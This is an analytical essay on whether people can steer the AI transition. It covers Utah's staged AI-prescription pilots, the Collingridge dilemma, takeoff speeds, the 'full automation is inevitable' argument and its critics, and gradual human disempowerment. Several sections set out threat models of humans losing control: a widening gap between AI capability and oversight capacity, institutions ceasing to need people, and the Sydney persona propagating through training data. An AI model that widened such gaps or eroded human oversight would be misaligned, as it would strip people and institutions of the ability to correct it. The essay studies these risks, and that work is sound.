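# Human control over outcomes during rapid AI deployment: whether people can steer the transition, how much they should try, and how fast it should go

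## What it means to steer a technology, and what counts as a gradual or a rapid transition

Artificial intelligence (AI) is taking over a growing share of people's work and decisions, and people disagree about whether human choices can still change where this leads. Steering a technology means deliberately trying to change which large-scale outcome it produces. For example, a government steers AI when it changes which jobs firms automate. If it pays benefits to workers who have lost their jobs to machines, it is reacting instead. The transition period runs from AI that assists people in most work to AI that can do nearly all of it without them.

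Arguments about this period often treat three questions as one: whether anyone can change the outcome, how strongly people should try, and how fast the change should go. An answer to one does not settle the others. Someone who accepts the inevitability argument, which holds that full automation (machines doing virtually every job better or more cheaply than people) will arrive whatever anyone decides, can still want it to arrive later so that workers have time to save or retrain. Someone else may believe that governments could redirect the technology but should leave it alone because officials often misjudge. Delay alone does not steer a technology, since the same firms could build the same systems under the same incentives five years later.

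### One system and a whole society

The word "control" also has two senses. Engineers usually mean that an AI system's operators can see what it does, limit it and switch it off. In the wider sense, human control means that people can in practice use their institutions to set important goals, challenge decisions and reverse arrangements. A society could have the first kind of control over every AI system and still lose the second. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a path to a permanent loss of human influence in which institutions hand authority to AI systems, come to depend on them and lose any realistic way to take it back. This need not begin with a disaster. According to the paper, delegation alone is not such a loss as long as people keep effective decision rights, can replace the system and have institutions able to revise the arrangement.

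A prescription service in Utah shows the difference on a small scale. In October 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported that the state had approved an AI from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne. Adult patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone, and the software picks from a short list of skin treatments. Normally only a licensed clinician may write these prescriptions. But Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can work with a field's regulator to relax a state rule for one company and one product for a limited time.

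In Utah's pilot of AI-issued prescriptions, physicians hand over to the software in three stages. Under the terms in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two physicians must at first approve every prescription before a pharmacy receives it. In the second stage, the software issues prescriptions itself and physicians then review them weekly. In the third, they audit a monthly sample of at least 10%. According to the company's figures in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), prior approval covers the first 100 patients and lasts at least four weeks, and full review after the fact covers up to 500 patients and lasts at least eight. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement between software and physicians, no serious adverse events and written permission from the state. ASCO AI in Oncology's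 *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third.

The state has firm control over this one product. It decides what the software may prescribe and to whom, excluding minors, pregnant patients and severe cases. The company must report a critical failure within 24 hours, after which physicians must again review every prescription in advance. The office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

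The evidence for each loosening is thinner than the thresholds suggest. If 100 patients pass through without serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 500 patients, that upper limit falls to about 0.6%. Sampling has similar limits. If the software issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and makes a particular mistake in two of them, a physician who checks 100 at random has about an 80% chance of missing both. Physicians also review every case with a side effect or an escalation, which helps with the mistakes that patients notice. This level of evidence and checking is probably good enough for acne cream.

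The stages don't settle what effect many such agreements will have together, or who gets to decide about that. Utah had already had this argument over an earlier pilot, in which software from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard of the agreement only once the service was live, and recommended immediate suspension. The state refused. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that physicians were still reviewing every renewal, that the state could change or cancel the pilot, and that the board has only an advisory role. This was a fair answer about patient safety that month, but it did not address the board's other complaint, that the state had given part of a physician's job to software without asking the body that oversees physicians.

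The arrangement later changed. The board now has a working group that comments on new proposals. Doctronic's software originally qualified for lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, but the office now requires 250 within each group of medications. The office also removed two drugs from the list. Whatever prompted these changes, they are an example of human control in practice, because officials could still revise the arrangement after people objected to it.

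It is harder to say whether they could do so after ten or fifty further approvals. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello warns that approving one use of AI in medicine soon leads to a far larger presence than anyone first intended. By then Utah had cleared another company to renew psychiatric drugs, and Doctronic was in talks with Arizona and Wyoming. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser says he hopes to reach patients from the age of 13 and sees promise in treating influenza and urinary tract infections. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and she asks whether the software is a medical device that needs federal review. The agreement's thresholds don't determine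 how many physicians Utah will train in ten years, or how it would withdraw software that its patients had come to rely on.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Part of the difficulty is timing, and the classic account of it is in *The social control of technology* by the British historian of science David Collingridge (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they cannot yet foresee its harms, and by the time the harms are plain, change has become slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) describes the book's main example, the car. In 1908 people could easily have altered its design and use, but they could not have predicted air pollution or the trouble with lead in gasoline. Today people know about these effects but struggle to change them.

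Technologies become harder to change over time for two reasons. First, they grow dependent on one another, so changing one means changing many. Second, firms and users with an interest in keeping a technology obstruct controls on it, as *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes.

Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to help, so he advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at small cost. Utah's pilot, with its one-year term and cancellation clause, follows that advice closely. But ease of correction costs money, and Croy objects that nobody can tell early on how much of it is worth buying. If no one in 1908 could foresee smog, no one could have judged how much to spend on monitoring it. People who are truly ignorant of the consequences have no reason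 to favor the correctable path over any other, and the dilemma is less severe where some prediction is possible. Croy therefore settles for a weaker rule, that some of the paths under development should be correctable. His objection defeats the claim that correctability is always worth the money, but it has less force where correctability is cheap, as it is for a few hundred acne patients.

The historical record also suggests that control doesn't always come too early or too late. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that rich democracies let polluting cars multiply and later cleaned them up, which was possible because even new engines emit familiar pollutants. Aviation and nuclear power became safe because a limited number of competent operators could build precautions into their equipment and routines. The article finds control hardest where the way a technology causes harm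 is new, where the harm depends on how people and politics respond, or where the capabilities are diffuse and hard to define. General-purpose AI seems to fit all three descriptions. Late control also counts as success only if the damage done in the meantime is reversible.

Faster adoption makes the dilemma worse. Let *L* be the time people need to learn what a technology does to them, and *E* the time until it is too entrenched to change easily. People have both the knowledge and the freedom to steer it only between *L* and *E*, which requires *L* to be shorter. If learning takes four years and entrenchment takes ten, they have six years to steer. Faster adoption shortens *E* directly. It also shortens *L*, because more users produce more evidence, but by less, because a harm that takes three years to appear still takes three years, and Utah's AI office still reports to its legislature once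 a year. If *E* falls to three years and *L* only to three and a half, the technology is entrenched before people have learned what it does to them.

Sienicki and Sienicki express a related idea as a difference, *G* = *C*(AI) − *C*(control), between what AI systems can do and the capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever AI capability grows faster than the capacity for control. They acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed unit. A widening gap does not prove that control has failed, since existing safeguards may be stronger than they need to be. AI might also speed up oversight, in which case the gap need not widen.

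### Determinism and lock-in

The Collingridge dilemma is distinct from technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and shapes society, with little room for choice. Strong determinism holds that inventions arrive when their preconditions exist, that societies that refuse them lose out to societies that accept them, and that the social result is much the same whatever anyone decides. Weak determinism holds that technology makes some outcomes easier and more likely and others harder, while laws, ownership and custom still decide among them. A weak determinist can therefore believe in very forceful steering. Collingridge was not a strong determinist, since on his account people do have a choice, although they have it when they know least.

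Lock-in is a state of affairs that is very hard or impossible to reverse. The car's entrenchment is a mild example, because it is hard but possible to undo. The extreme case is permanent human disempowerment, which Sienicki and Sienicki define as humanity losing meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and every realistic means of regaining it, possibly while people still live in comfort. Lock-in does not require determinism, since a deliberate choice can close off the future as thoroughly as drift can. This is a reason to be cautious about very strong steering as well as about not steering at all.

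### Capability, diffusion and takeoff speed

Whether a transition counts as gradual depends on whether one measures capability growth or diffusion. Capability growth is the improvement in what AI systems can do. Diffusion is their spread into use, and it can be much slower. For example, Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that Nolla had tested its software on more than 10,000 cases before launch. After launch, Nolla could treat only 100 patients, and a physician had to approve each prescription.

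"Takeoff speed" can mean how quickly AI moves from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or how quickly the economy speeds up as a result. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a takeoff fast if it takes days, weeks or months, and slow if it takes years or decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose categories AI Impacts quotes, calls it fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. A three-year takeoff is therefore slow on the first scale and moderate on the second. Open Philanthropy measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. This is a measure of capability because it counts what AI *could* automate.

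The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, proposed a measure based on world output instead. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. (He expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one in the same way.) An economy that doubles in *T* years grows on average by 2^(1/*T*) − 1 a year, which gives these rates:

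| Time for world output to double | Average annual growth |
|---|---|
| 25 years | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The top row is roughly the present pace, based on the 25-year figure in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Even a "slow" transition includes a period of growth nearly seven times as fast as today's.

A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and fast if it doesn't. Suppose output grows by 10%, 15%, 25% and 40% in successive years and then by 100%. It has more than doubled in the four years before the 100% year, so the takeoff is slow. If growth in those four years is instead 3%, 3%, 10% and 20%, output has risen by only 40% before the 100% year, so the takeoff is fast.

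Economic output reflects only the technology people use, so this measure depends on how widely AI is adopted as well as on what it can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued for the fast view, objects to the measure for this reason, according to Astral Codex Ten. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for years after the cars work, and output statistics would show little during that time even as AI kept improving in the laboratories. If he is right, rules that slow adoption give society time to adapt but don't protect against a danger that arises before anyone deploys the system.

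Whether a slow or a fast takeoff is more likely is a separate debate, but a slow one would not necessarily be easier to steer. Astral Codex Ten expects a slow takeoff to give warning and many chances to intervene, but with the usual muddle of competing firms and governments, and nobody able to direct the whole transition. A fast takeoff would give little warning, and whoever built the first AI system to take off might direct it all.

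## The claim that full automation is inevitable

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes an unusually plain case for strong determinism about AI. All three work at Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy. They deny that anyone really chooses between AI that helps people with their jobs and AI that does the jobs instead. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but can't keep it from the valley floor. In their view, people can only decide whether to hurry full automation along or wait for somebody else to do it.

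The argument has four steps. Physics and earlier inventions determine the order in which technologies arrive, usually soon after they become possible. Nobody can forgo a technology that gives its adopters a quick and overwhelming advantage, unless some substitute works about as well. AI that replaces workers entirely is such a technology. Since full automation will do far more good than harm, people should want it sooner.

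The essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers to join Mechanize, so its authors stand to gain if readers believe them. That doesn't refute the essay. Drago, who answers it step by step in *Technocalvinism*, has a stake too, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, a company building the kind of personal AI he recommends instead.

"Inevitable" can mean that a technology will come at all, that it will come at about a certain time, or that it will come in a certain form. Barnett and colleagues' argument depends on the first and third claims. They give up much of the second when they accept that barriers cause delay.

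### Simultaneous discovery

Barnett and colleagues think it is normal for several people to reach an invention at about the same time, in which case it would have arrived without any one of them. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found that they could smelt aluminum by dissolving aluminum oxide in molten cryolite and running an electric current through it. On the same day in February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyers filed a patent application for the telephone and Elisha Gray's lawyers filed a caveat (notice of an application to come) for nearly the same design. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each had a jet engine running in 1937.

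The record of important inventions mostly supports this. Brian Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, examined about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. In 105 cases (55%), more than one person had described a workable version or seriously tried to build one, and in 72 (38%), at least two had succeeded or come close. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, reports that almost all significant new technologies have two or more independent inventors at nearly the same time. Potter's numbers don't support "almost all", and he admits that independence is often hard to judge. Thomas Hancock, for instance, developed his process for vulcanizing rubber only after taking apart a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber.

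Simultaneous discovery is much rarer for ordinary ideas. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews the research and puts the chance that someone else makes the same discovery at about the same time at 2–3% for a typical scientific paper. For patents, one count of legal disputes between rival inventors implies only about 0.02%. If a scientist drops an idea and each year there is a 2–3% chance that someone else publishes it, the chance that nobody has done so after twenty years is 54% to 67% (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). If the idea is important enough to attract many people and the yearly chance is 10%, that falls to about 12% (0.9²⁰). Clancy concludes that the main lines of human knowledge are robust, but the details could have turned out differently.

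Coincidences can also prove only so much. A list of historic inventions leaves out those that nobody made, and most of Potter's inventors lived in trading, competing industrial countries, where they could read much the same science and buy much the same materials. If two of them hit on the same process, their society would probably have got it from somebody, but this is much weaker evidence of what a society with other institutions would have looked for. When the First World War cut scientists off from their colleagues on the enemy side, the titles of their papers grew less alike with every year of fighting, according to research that Clancy describes. The work of Soviet and American mathematicians diverged in the same way during the Cold War.

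Barnett and colleagues offer one data point for AI itself. They estimate that enough computing power to train a GPT-4-level model first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Drago replies that this speed owed a lot to choices that the pursuit of profit did not require. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when it could have kept it secret. OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donations, and released ChatGPT although most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. Drago thinks such decisions brought general AI decades closer.

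People probably can't shift the timing of a breakthrough by decades. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the key ideas for training neural networks existed long before computing was cheap enough to use them. Once it was, any doctoral student could have tried them. He argues that a breakthrough becomes likely within a certain window, and people decide when in that window it happens.

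### What isolated civilizations had in common

Barnett and colleagues argue that societies at the same stage of development must end up with the same tools, because there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. They infer this from similarities between the Aztecs and the Spaniards when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519. The two peoples' ancestors had been out of contact for more than 10,000 years, yet both societies had irrigated fields, street grids around central plazas, dyed cotton, money, tax officials, a nobility and a monarch.

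Parts of their list are shaky. They credit both peoples with the concept of zero, but the famous American zero is Maya, and the Spaniards got theirs from India through the Arabs. They credit both with standing professional armies, though most Aztec soldiers were commoners who went home after the campaign. They also list the wheel among the things that distant civilizations developed independently, which gives Drago his best historical example. Mesoamerican craftsmen put wheels on small figurines, and the Maya built raised limestone roads, one of them over sixty miles long, but nobody there built a cart.

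The usual explanation is that Mesoamerica had no animals fit to pull carts. Drago thinks this is too simple, because people can push wheelbarrows without animals, and the Incas had llamas but used them only as pack animals. European history partly supports him, since carts were in use there for thousands of years before wheelbarrows became common in the later Middle Ages. But wheels were of little use on steep ground without oxen, so their absence is only weak evidence against the narrower claim that *useful* technologies spread. The example counts against the idea that all societies find the same solution, but it doesn't show whether they would pass up a large and obvious advantage.

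He overstates some of his other examples. The Greeks did build a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC that nobody matched for well over a thousand years. He also calls Roman concrete the most resilient ever made. It lasts remarkably well in seawater, but modern concrete bears heavier loads, and engineers had good water-resistant cement again by the early nineteenth century.

Even the same invention could have different effects in different places. Chinese printers had movable type about four centuries before Gutenberg, but most kept carving whole pages into wood because movable type required casting and sorting thousands of characters. European printers needed only a few dozen letters, and movable type transformed their trade.

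Isolated societies converged on farming, cities and taxes, though often thousands of years apart. The Aztecs might have developed steel and ocean-going ships in some later century, but that didn't help them when the Spanish arrived.

### Which technologies have people held back?

Barnett and colleagues accept that restraint sometimes works, since governments have held back nuclear power, especially in the United States. But they think this was easy because coal, oil, gas and dams supply energy at a similar price. They consider nuclear weapons a better test because no conventional weapon matches them. Many countries built nuclear weapons and kept stockpiling them despite international efforts to stop this.

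The result of this test is less clear than they suggest. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, though President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be fifteen to twenty-five in the 1970s. South Africa built a small arsenal and dismantled it. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. Germany, Japan and South Korea could all have built a bomb long ago. A determinist can reply that American weapons protect all three, which is a kind of substitute for having their own, and that no great power has disarmed. That seems right, but there are still many possible outcomes between everyone having a technology and nobody having it.

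Three more of their examples concern a government that tried to keep a tool, or some use of it, from other people:

- **Printing.** Catholic monarchies censored and licensed printers in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries and, on the essay's account, failed to stop Protestantism. But these rulers wanted presses, and used them. They objected to certain books, and in Spain and Italy, which stayed Catholic, censorship did much of what they hoped.
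- **Industrial machinery.** Britain made it illegal to export its machines, and smugglers and emigrants carried the designs abroad regardless. The essay dates this to the early nineteenth century, but the main bans go back to the 1770s and 1780s and Parliament lifted the last of them in 1843. Samuel Slater had left for America in 1789 with the design of a spinning mill in his head.
- **Encryption.** In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper chip, which gave the government a way to read messages. The essay has these efforts collapsing within five years and speaks of officials "prosecuting developers". The chip did fail that fast. Export limits lasted until about 2000, and in the best-known case, that of Phil Zimmermann, prosecutors investigated for three years and never brought charges.

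The second and third cases show that it is hard to deny others a technology they badly want. Even that can work for a long time. China kept silk-making secret from the West for many centuries, though anyone who stole the secret could have made a fortune. Denying a technology to others is different from forgoing it oneself. The essay has two examples of societies forgoing a technology, nuclear power and human cloning, and restraint has worked in both.

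Barnett and colleagues argue that people have forgone cloning because even a perfect technique would take decades to yield any competitive advantage, and it has been feasible for only about one generation. This explanation and the one about energy substitutes are both plausible. But without those two cases, there are hardly any in which people tried to forgo a technology with quick and overwhelming advantages, so the rule has had few tests.

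This is close to Drago's complaint that the position is unfalsifiable, because whether a technology's advantage counts as decisive depends on whether people adopt it. He also notes that the claim narrows from technologies in general to those with a decisive advantage. The narrower claim could be tested if someone rated a technology's advantage in advance and set a deadline, for example by predicting that "countries able to gain several percentage points of growth a year from full automation will adopt it within thirty years." Without a deadline, the prediction that "humanity will get there eventually" can't be proved wrong as long as there are people.

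### Competition and the price of abstaining

In academic research on technological determinism in 2015, Dafoe proposed an explanation for why groups that adopt a new technology win out over those that don't, and he later discussed it with 80,000 Hours. Scholars who follow inventors from day to day tend to find people making choices, while scholars who look at whole centuries tend to find trends that nobody chose. He thinks both are right at their own scale and that selection connects them. Any group may ignore a new technology, but if one group uses it and becomes richer or better armed, the rest come under pressure to copy it, and those that refuse lose resources to those that don't. He says technology only opens the door, and military and economic competition "forces us through". This can happen even if nobody likes the result, and it doesn't take many wars, because governments see the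 threat coming and adapt beforehand.

Dafoe's main example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years, gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until, in his telling, the Japanese had forgotten how. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships and demonstrated his cannon. Within fifteen years the shogunate had fallen, and the new government set out to learn everything it could from the West.

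Japan stopped improving its guns, but the story that it forgot them is a legend. The shoguns restricted gunmaking, while regional lords kept their arsenals and farmers used guns to protect their crops from animals. The case still supports Dafoe's mechanism, and it shows that the delay can last more than two centuries. As he acknowledges, the delay lasted because stronger powers left Japan alone, and Japan had the choice only as long as they did.

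His second example is British electricity. He says small local power stations suited the country's preference for local government until the Second World War made their cost unbearable and Britain adopted a national grid. The dates are wrong. Parliament voted for the grid in 1926 and it was running in the 1930s, so high costs were enough to bring the change without the war.

The pressure to adopt a technology builds over time. Suppose two countries start with equal output, and one adopts a technology and grows 10% a year while the other abstains and grows 2%. After *t* years the adopter's output is (1.10/1.02)^*t* times the abstainer's, which is 1.08 times after one year, 2.1 after ten and 4.5 after twenty. The abstainer hardly notices the gap in the first year, but after twenty years it would have to spend nearly 14% of its output on defense to match an adopter spending 3%.

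Under the same formula, the time an adopter needs to catch up depends on its starting size. An abstainer that starts four times as large as the adopter stays ahead for about 18 years. If all the large economies abstain and the only adopter starts with 1% of world output, it needs about 61 years to equal the rest combined. These estimates cover only output, and a new weapon could give the adopter an advantage much sooner. Still, selection works quickly only when an already powerful country adopts, and several such countries are candidates to adopt AI.

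Selection also eliminates people who refuse a technology only if they must compete with those who use it. Keller, a self-described technodeterminist, points out in the reply *Water Above the Ocean* that the Amish still exist despite every incentive of the modern world. But they live inside a country whose army and economy use all the technology they refuse. The whole country could refuse it too only if someone else protected it.

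Together, the coincidences among inventors and the selection mechanism make a fairly strong case for the first claim. If AI that replaces workers brings very large gains, and several powerful countries can build it, some country probably will. The conclusion depends on the size of those gains, which is still a forecast for full automation.

### Single decisions and joint ones

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. Some critics of determinism take this as proof that history can depend on one person, and therefore that its course is not fixed. Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide how to respond, so the usual claim that a different report from him would have meant nuclear war is overstated. But he plainly made war less likely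 on a night when it could have happened.

Petrov's decision could not remove the missiles, which the two superpowers had been building for decades for the reasons Dafoe gives. The example therefore barely weakens the claim about which technologies arrive. It seriously weakens the claim that people's choices don't affect where those technologies lead, because the same nuclear technology can exist with or without a nuclear war.

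Many people deciding together could in principle do more. In the two-country example, neither country falls behind if both abstain, so the pressure comes from their failure to agree as much as from the technology. The ability to agree can also grow. In 1900 no great power would have let a rival's officers inspect its arsenals, but from 1988 American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile bases under a treaty. Dafoe himself told 80,000 Hours that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era and that the world now has much more of a common culture, which weakens the selection he describes.

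This objection addresses the essay's weakest point, since Barnett and colleagues treat humanity's poor coordination as being as fixed as the laws of physics. The objection's own weakness is timing. Inspections came more than forty years after the first atomic bomb, and only two governments had to agree to them. If full automation is ten or twenty years away, institutions able to hold it back would have to develop faster than any comparable ones have. Meanwhile, competition would continue and might gradually erode people's influence over the economy and the state.

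### Replacing workers or assisting them

Mechanize most needs the third claim, about form, and the essay supports it mainly with a thought experiment about cleaning rooms. One could give a cleaner better tools or build a robot that cleans the room alone. A cleaner with better tools still has to be in the room, whereas a factory can turn out a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms at once with no cleaners. Barnett and colleagues extend this to virtually every job, arguing that AI will assist people until it is good enough to do without them, and will then replace them.

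The logic is sound over a long enough period. Suppose that with the best possible tools, a task that used to take an hour still needs six minutes of a person's time. One worker can then do at most ten times as much as before. If every job were like this and the number of workers stayed the same, output could rise tenfold before people became the bottleneck. An economy growing 10% a year would take 24 years to get that far. On these assumptions, assistance would eventually fall behind, as the essay says, but it need not slow growth for a couple of decades.

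Selection depends on the difference between full automation and AI that only assists workers. The essay instead compares AI with no AI when it warns that nations that abstain will fall far behind. The table shows the lead of a country that automates fully and grows 10% a year over one that uses only assistive AI.

| Growth with assistive AI | Lead after 1 year | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
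| 2% | 1.08 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| 6% | 1.04 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 9% | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Nobody knows which row is realistic. In the top row, assistive AI adds nothing to the abstainer's 2%, and competition soon forces the country to automate too. In the bottom row, a country could keep people at work for a generation and end up about 17% poorer than its rival, which many voters might accept.

Drago believes that people can also create substitutes for a technology. His example is renewable energy. Wind and solar power could not compete with coal for a long time, but governments subsidized them, manufacturers learned to make them cheaply as volumes grew, and now they compete on price. He puts renewables' share of electricity at close to half, which is about right for the European Union but too high for the world, where it was about a third in 2025. Barnett and colleagues could reply that they already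 use energy as an example of a field with substitutes, but the good substitute did not exist until people paid to develop it. If our ability to restrain a technology depends on its substitutes, and people can create substitutes, then restraint is partly a matter of choice.

He names two ways to steer AI. The first is through researchers' choices about where to work. So few people can advance the frontier that Meta reportedly offered one researcher a billion dollars and raised the offer when the researcher refused, and people that scarce can affect the field's direction by choosing their employer. They have this influence only while AI research needs them, and automating that research is among the leading companies' main aims. The second is through what he calls countermarkets, in which people who fear for their jobs pay for tools that keep them competitive. With so many customers, he argues,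 the makers will improve these tools quickly. But he acknowledges that the tools have to arrive before too many people lose their incomes and stop being good customers. Governments could also adopt policies that favor assistive tools, though officials would have to be able to identify them.

Dafoe is skeptical about steering of this kind. It requires spotting two technical paths that would both work and foreseeing where each leads, and he told 80,000 Hours that both tasks are hard. He also suspects that most stories about a better path not taken are overstated. Even so, he considers the idea very important because AI safety research depends on it.

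Keller starts from determinism and reaches a similar view. Keller argues that Britain was always going to lose its empire because it was too small to hold one together. Yet the United States fought a war to leave, Canada and Australia left gradually and peacefully, and India's independence came with a partition that displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands. The outcome was broadly the same in each case, but how it came about mattered more to the people involved.

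The evidence supports the three claims to very different degrees. Some powerful country will likely automate most work if it can and if the gains are large. The date could vary by years at least, and past delays have sometimes lasted centuries, though seldom in countries with strong rivals nearby. There is very little evidence for or against the claim about what form automation will take, because nobody has measured how much a country would lose by keeping people in the work.

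The essay's last step is to argue that full automation, having been called inevitable, should come sooner. Barnett and colleagues want to hurry mainly because automated research could produce cures for people who are alive now and won't be in fifty years. This is a serious reason, but it assumes that human effort can move the date. If effort can bring full automation forward, it can also delay it, which raises the question of what people would do with the extra time. The essay barely addresses this, devoting two short paragraphs to the benefits of automation and not describing the costs. Barnett had described one cost earlier in 2025, in a passage Drago quotes, where he put the chance that human wages fall below what a person needs to survive at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Mechanize's answer is that people will live on investments, welfare and charity instead,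 which would require governments to be willing to redistribute a great deal of money and to arrange it in time.

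## Gradual disempowerment: losing control without a takeover

Mechanize's answer works only if governments and companies keep serving people they no longer need anything from. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt that they would. They use the title phrase for a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, which they say could happen without any AI system seizing power or disobeying its operators. Companies, officials and ordinary users would each hand work to AI because it did the job better or more cheaply, and together these decisions would remove institutions' reasons for serving people.

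### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. They also influence them implicitly, because institutions can't function without people. A company needs workers, and customers with wages to spend. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and can't antagonize too many of them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the implicit influence matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

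They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well now, but that nothing guarantees this. As AI takes over more of the work and thinking, they expect these systems to depend less on people and both kinds of influence to weaken. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people did. Trouble in one system will then spread to the others, until people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps can't even feed themselves.

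### The economy, culture and the state

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output. A café sells coffee because its customers want it and have money, and they have money mostly because somebody needs their work. Earlier machines still left work for people. A calculator did the arithmetic, but a person had to decide what to calculate. AI could do both, in which case wages would shrink and companies would have less reason to make what wage earners want.

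Several incentives push firms to rely on AI instead of people. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must pay payroll taxes and a minimum wage for people but not for software. Firms and students will stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, so human ability may decline before AI has replaced it. And a company that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to one that doesn't.

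Wages may give little warning of this loss of control. In a simplified simulation in the paper, they rise as machines take over more tasks, then collapse before machines take over the last ones. People might still be comfortable afterwards. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people grow richer through shares or public payments but direct an ever smaller part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is wealthy.

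The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to carry them, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and increasingly "read" cultural material themselves, so ideas depend less on people to survive. The paper's example is Sydney, an emotionally volatile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behavior in an unrelated model from Meta. The episode did little harm, but it shows a cultural pattern surviving partly because machines reproduce it easily, although people found Sydney fascinating and did most of the spreading.

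Governments need people for money, force and administration. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded mainly by oil, which can ignore their citizens because they hardly tax them. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position. It could also do without soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd, and AI surveillance might let it stop a protest before it began. Elections could continue while ministers relied on AI to draft new laws and interpret existing ones.

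Pensioners complicate this part of the theory. They do little paid work and don't serve in armies, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. Votes can evidently protect people whose labor nobody needs. But today's pensioners worked for decades, and they have children and neighbors who still work. Nobody knows whether the vote would protect a whole population that had stopped working.

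### How the losses reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to keep another in check only moves the problem. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for instance, citizens who used to fund the state would depend on it, while the state would depend less on them. A government that regulated AI-made media to protect its citizens would gain power over what they believe. Giving voters more direct power over the government would give more influence to the media that shape what those voters want. Companies can also spend their profits on changing both law and opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

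The loss of control could become effectively irreversible, even though nobody had chosen it, because it weakens the means of reversing it. To regain control, people would need money, public debate or the ability to disrupt things, and they would have less of each. They would also need skills that few had practiced for a generation. A country that tried to regain control alone would give up growth and fall behind its rivals, which is the same pressure behind the inevitability argument.

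This argument makes a good case that reversal gets harder with time, but it doesn't identify a point at which reversal becomes impossible. Kulveit and colleagues list finding such thresholds as an open research question. They believe people can still intervene, for example by taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and building faster democratic procedures. But they expect limits on AI to be stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more it costs them.

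### A model of human-run and AI-run firms

The speed of the change depends on how much faster AI-run firms grow. Kulveit and colleagues give no figure, but a simple model shows what different figures would imply. Suppose that people run some firms and AI runs the rest, and that the AI-run firms' output grows faster by a constant gap *d*. If human-run output grows as e^(*gt*) and AI-run output as e^((*g*+*d*)*t*), the ratio of the first to the second is

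*R*(*t*) = *R*(0) × e^(−*dt*)

and the human-run share of the total is *R*/(1 + *R*). An economy that starts out 90% human-run has *R*(0) = 9.

| Growth gap | Human-run share after 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 88% | 86% | 80% |
| 10 points | 77% | 55% | 14% |
| 50 points | 6% | under 0.1% | practically zero |

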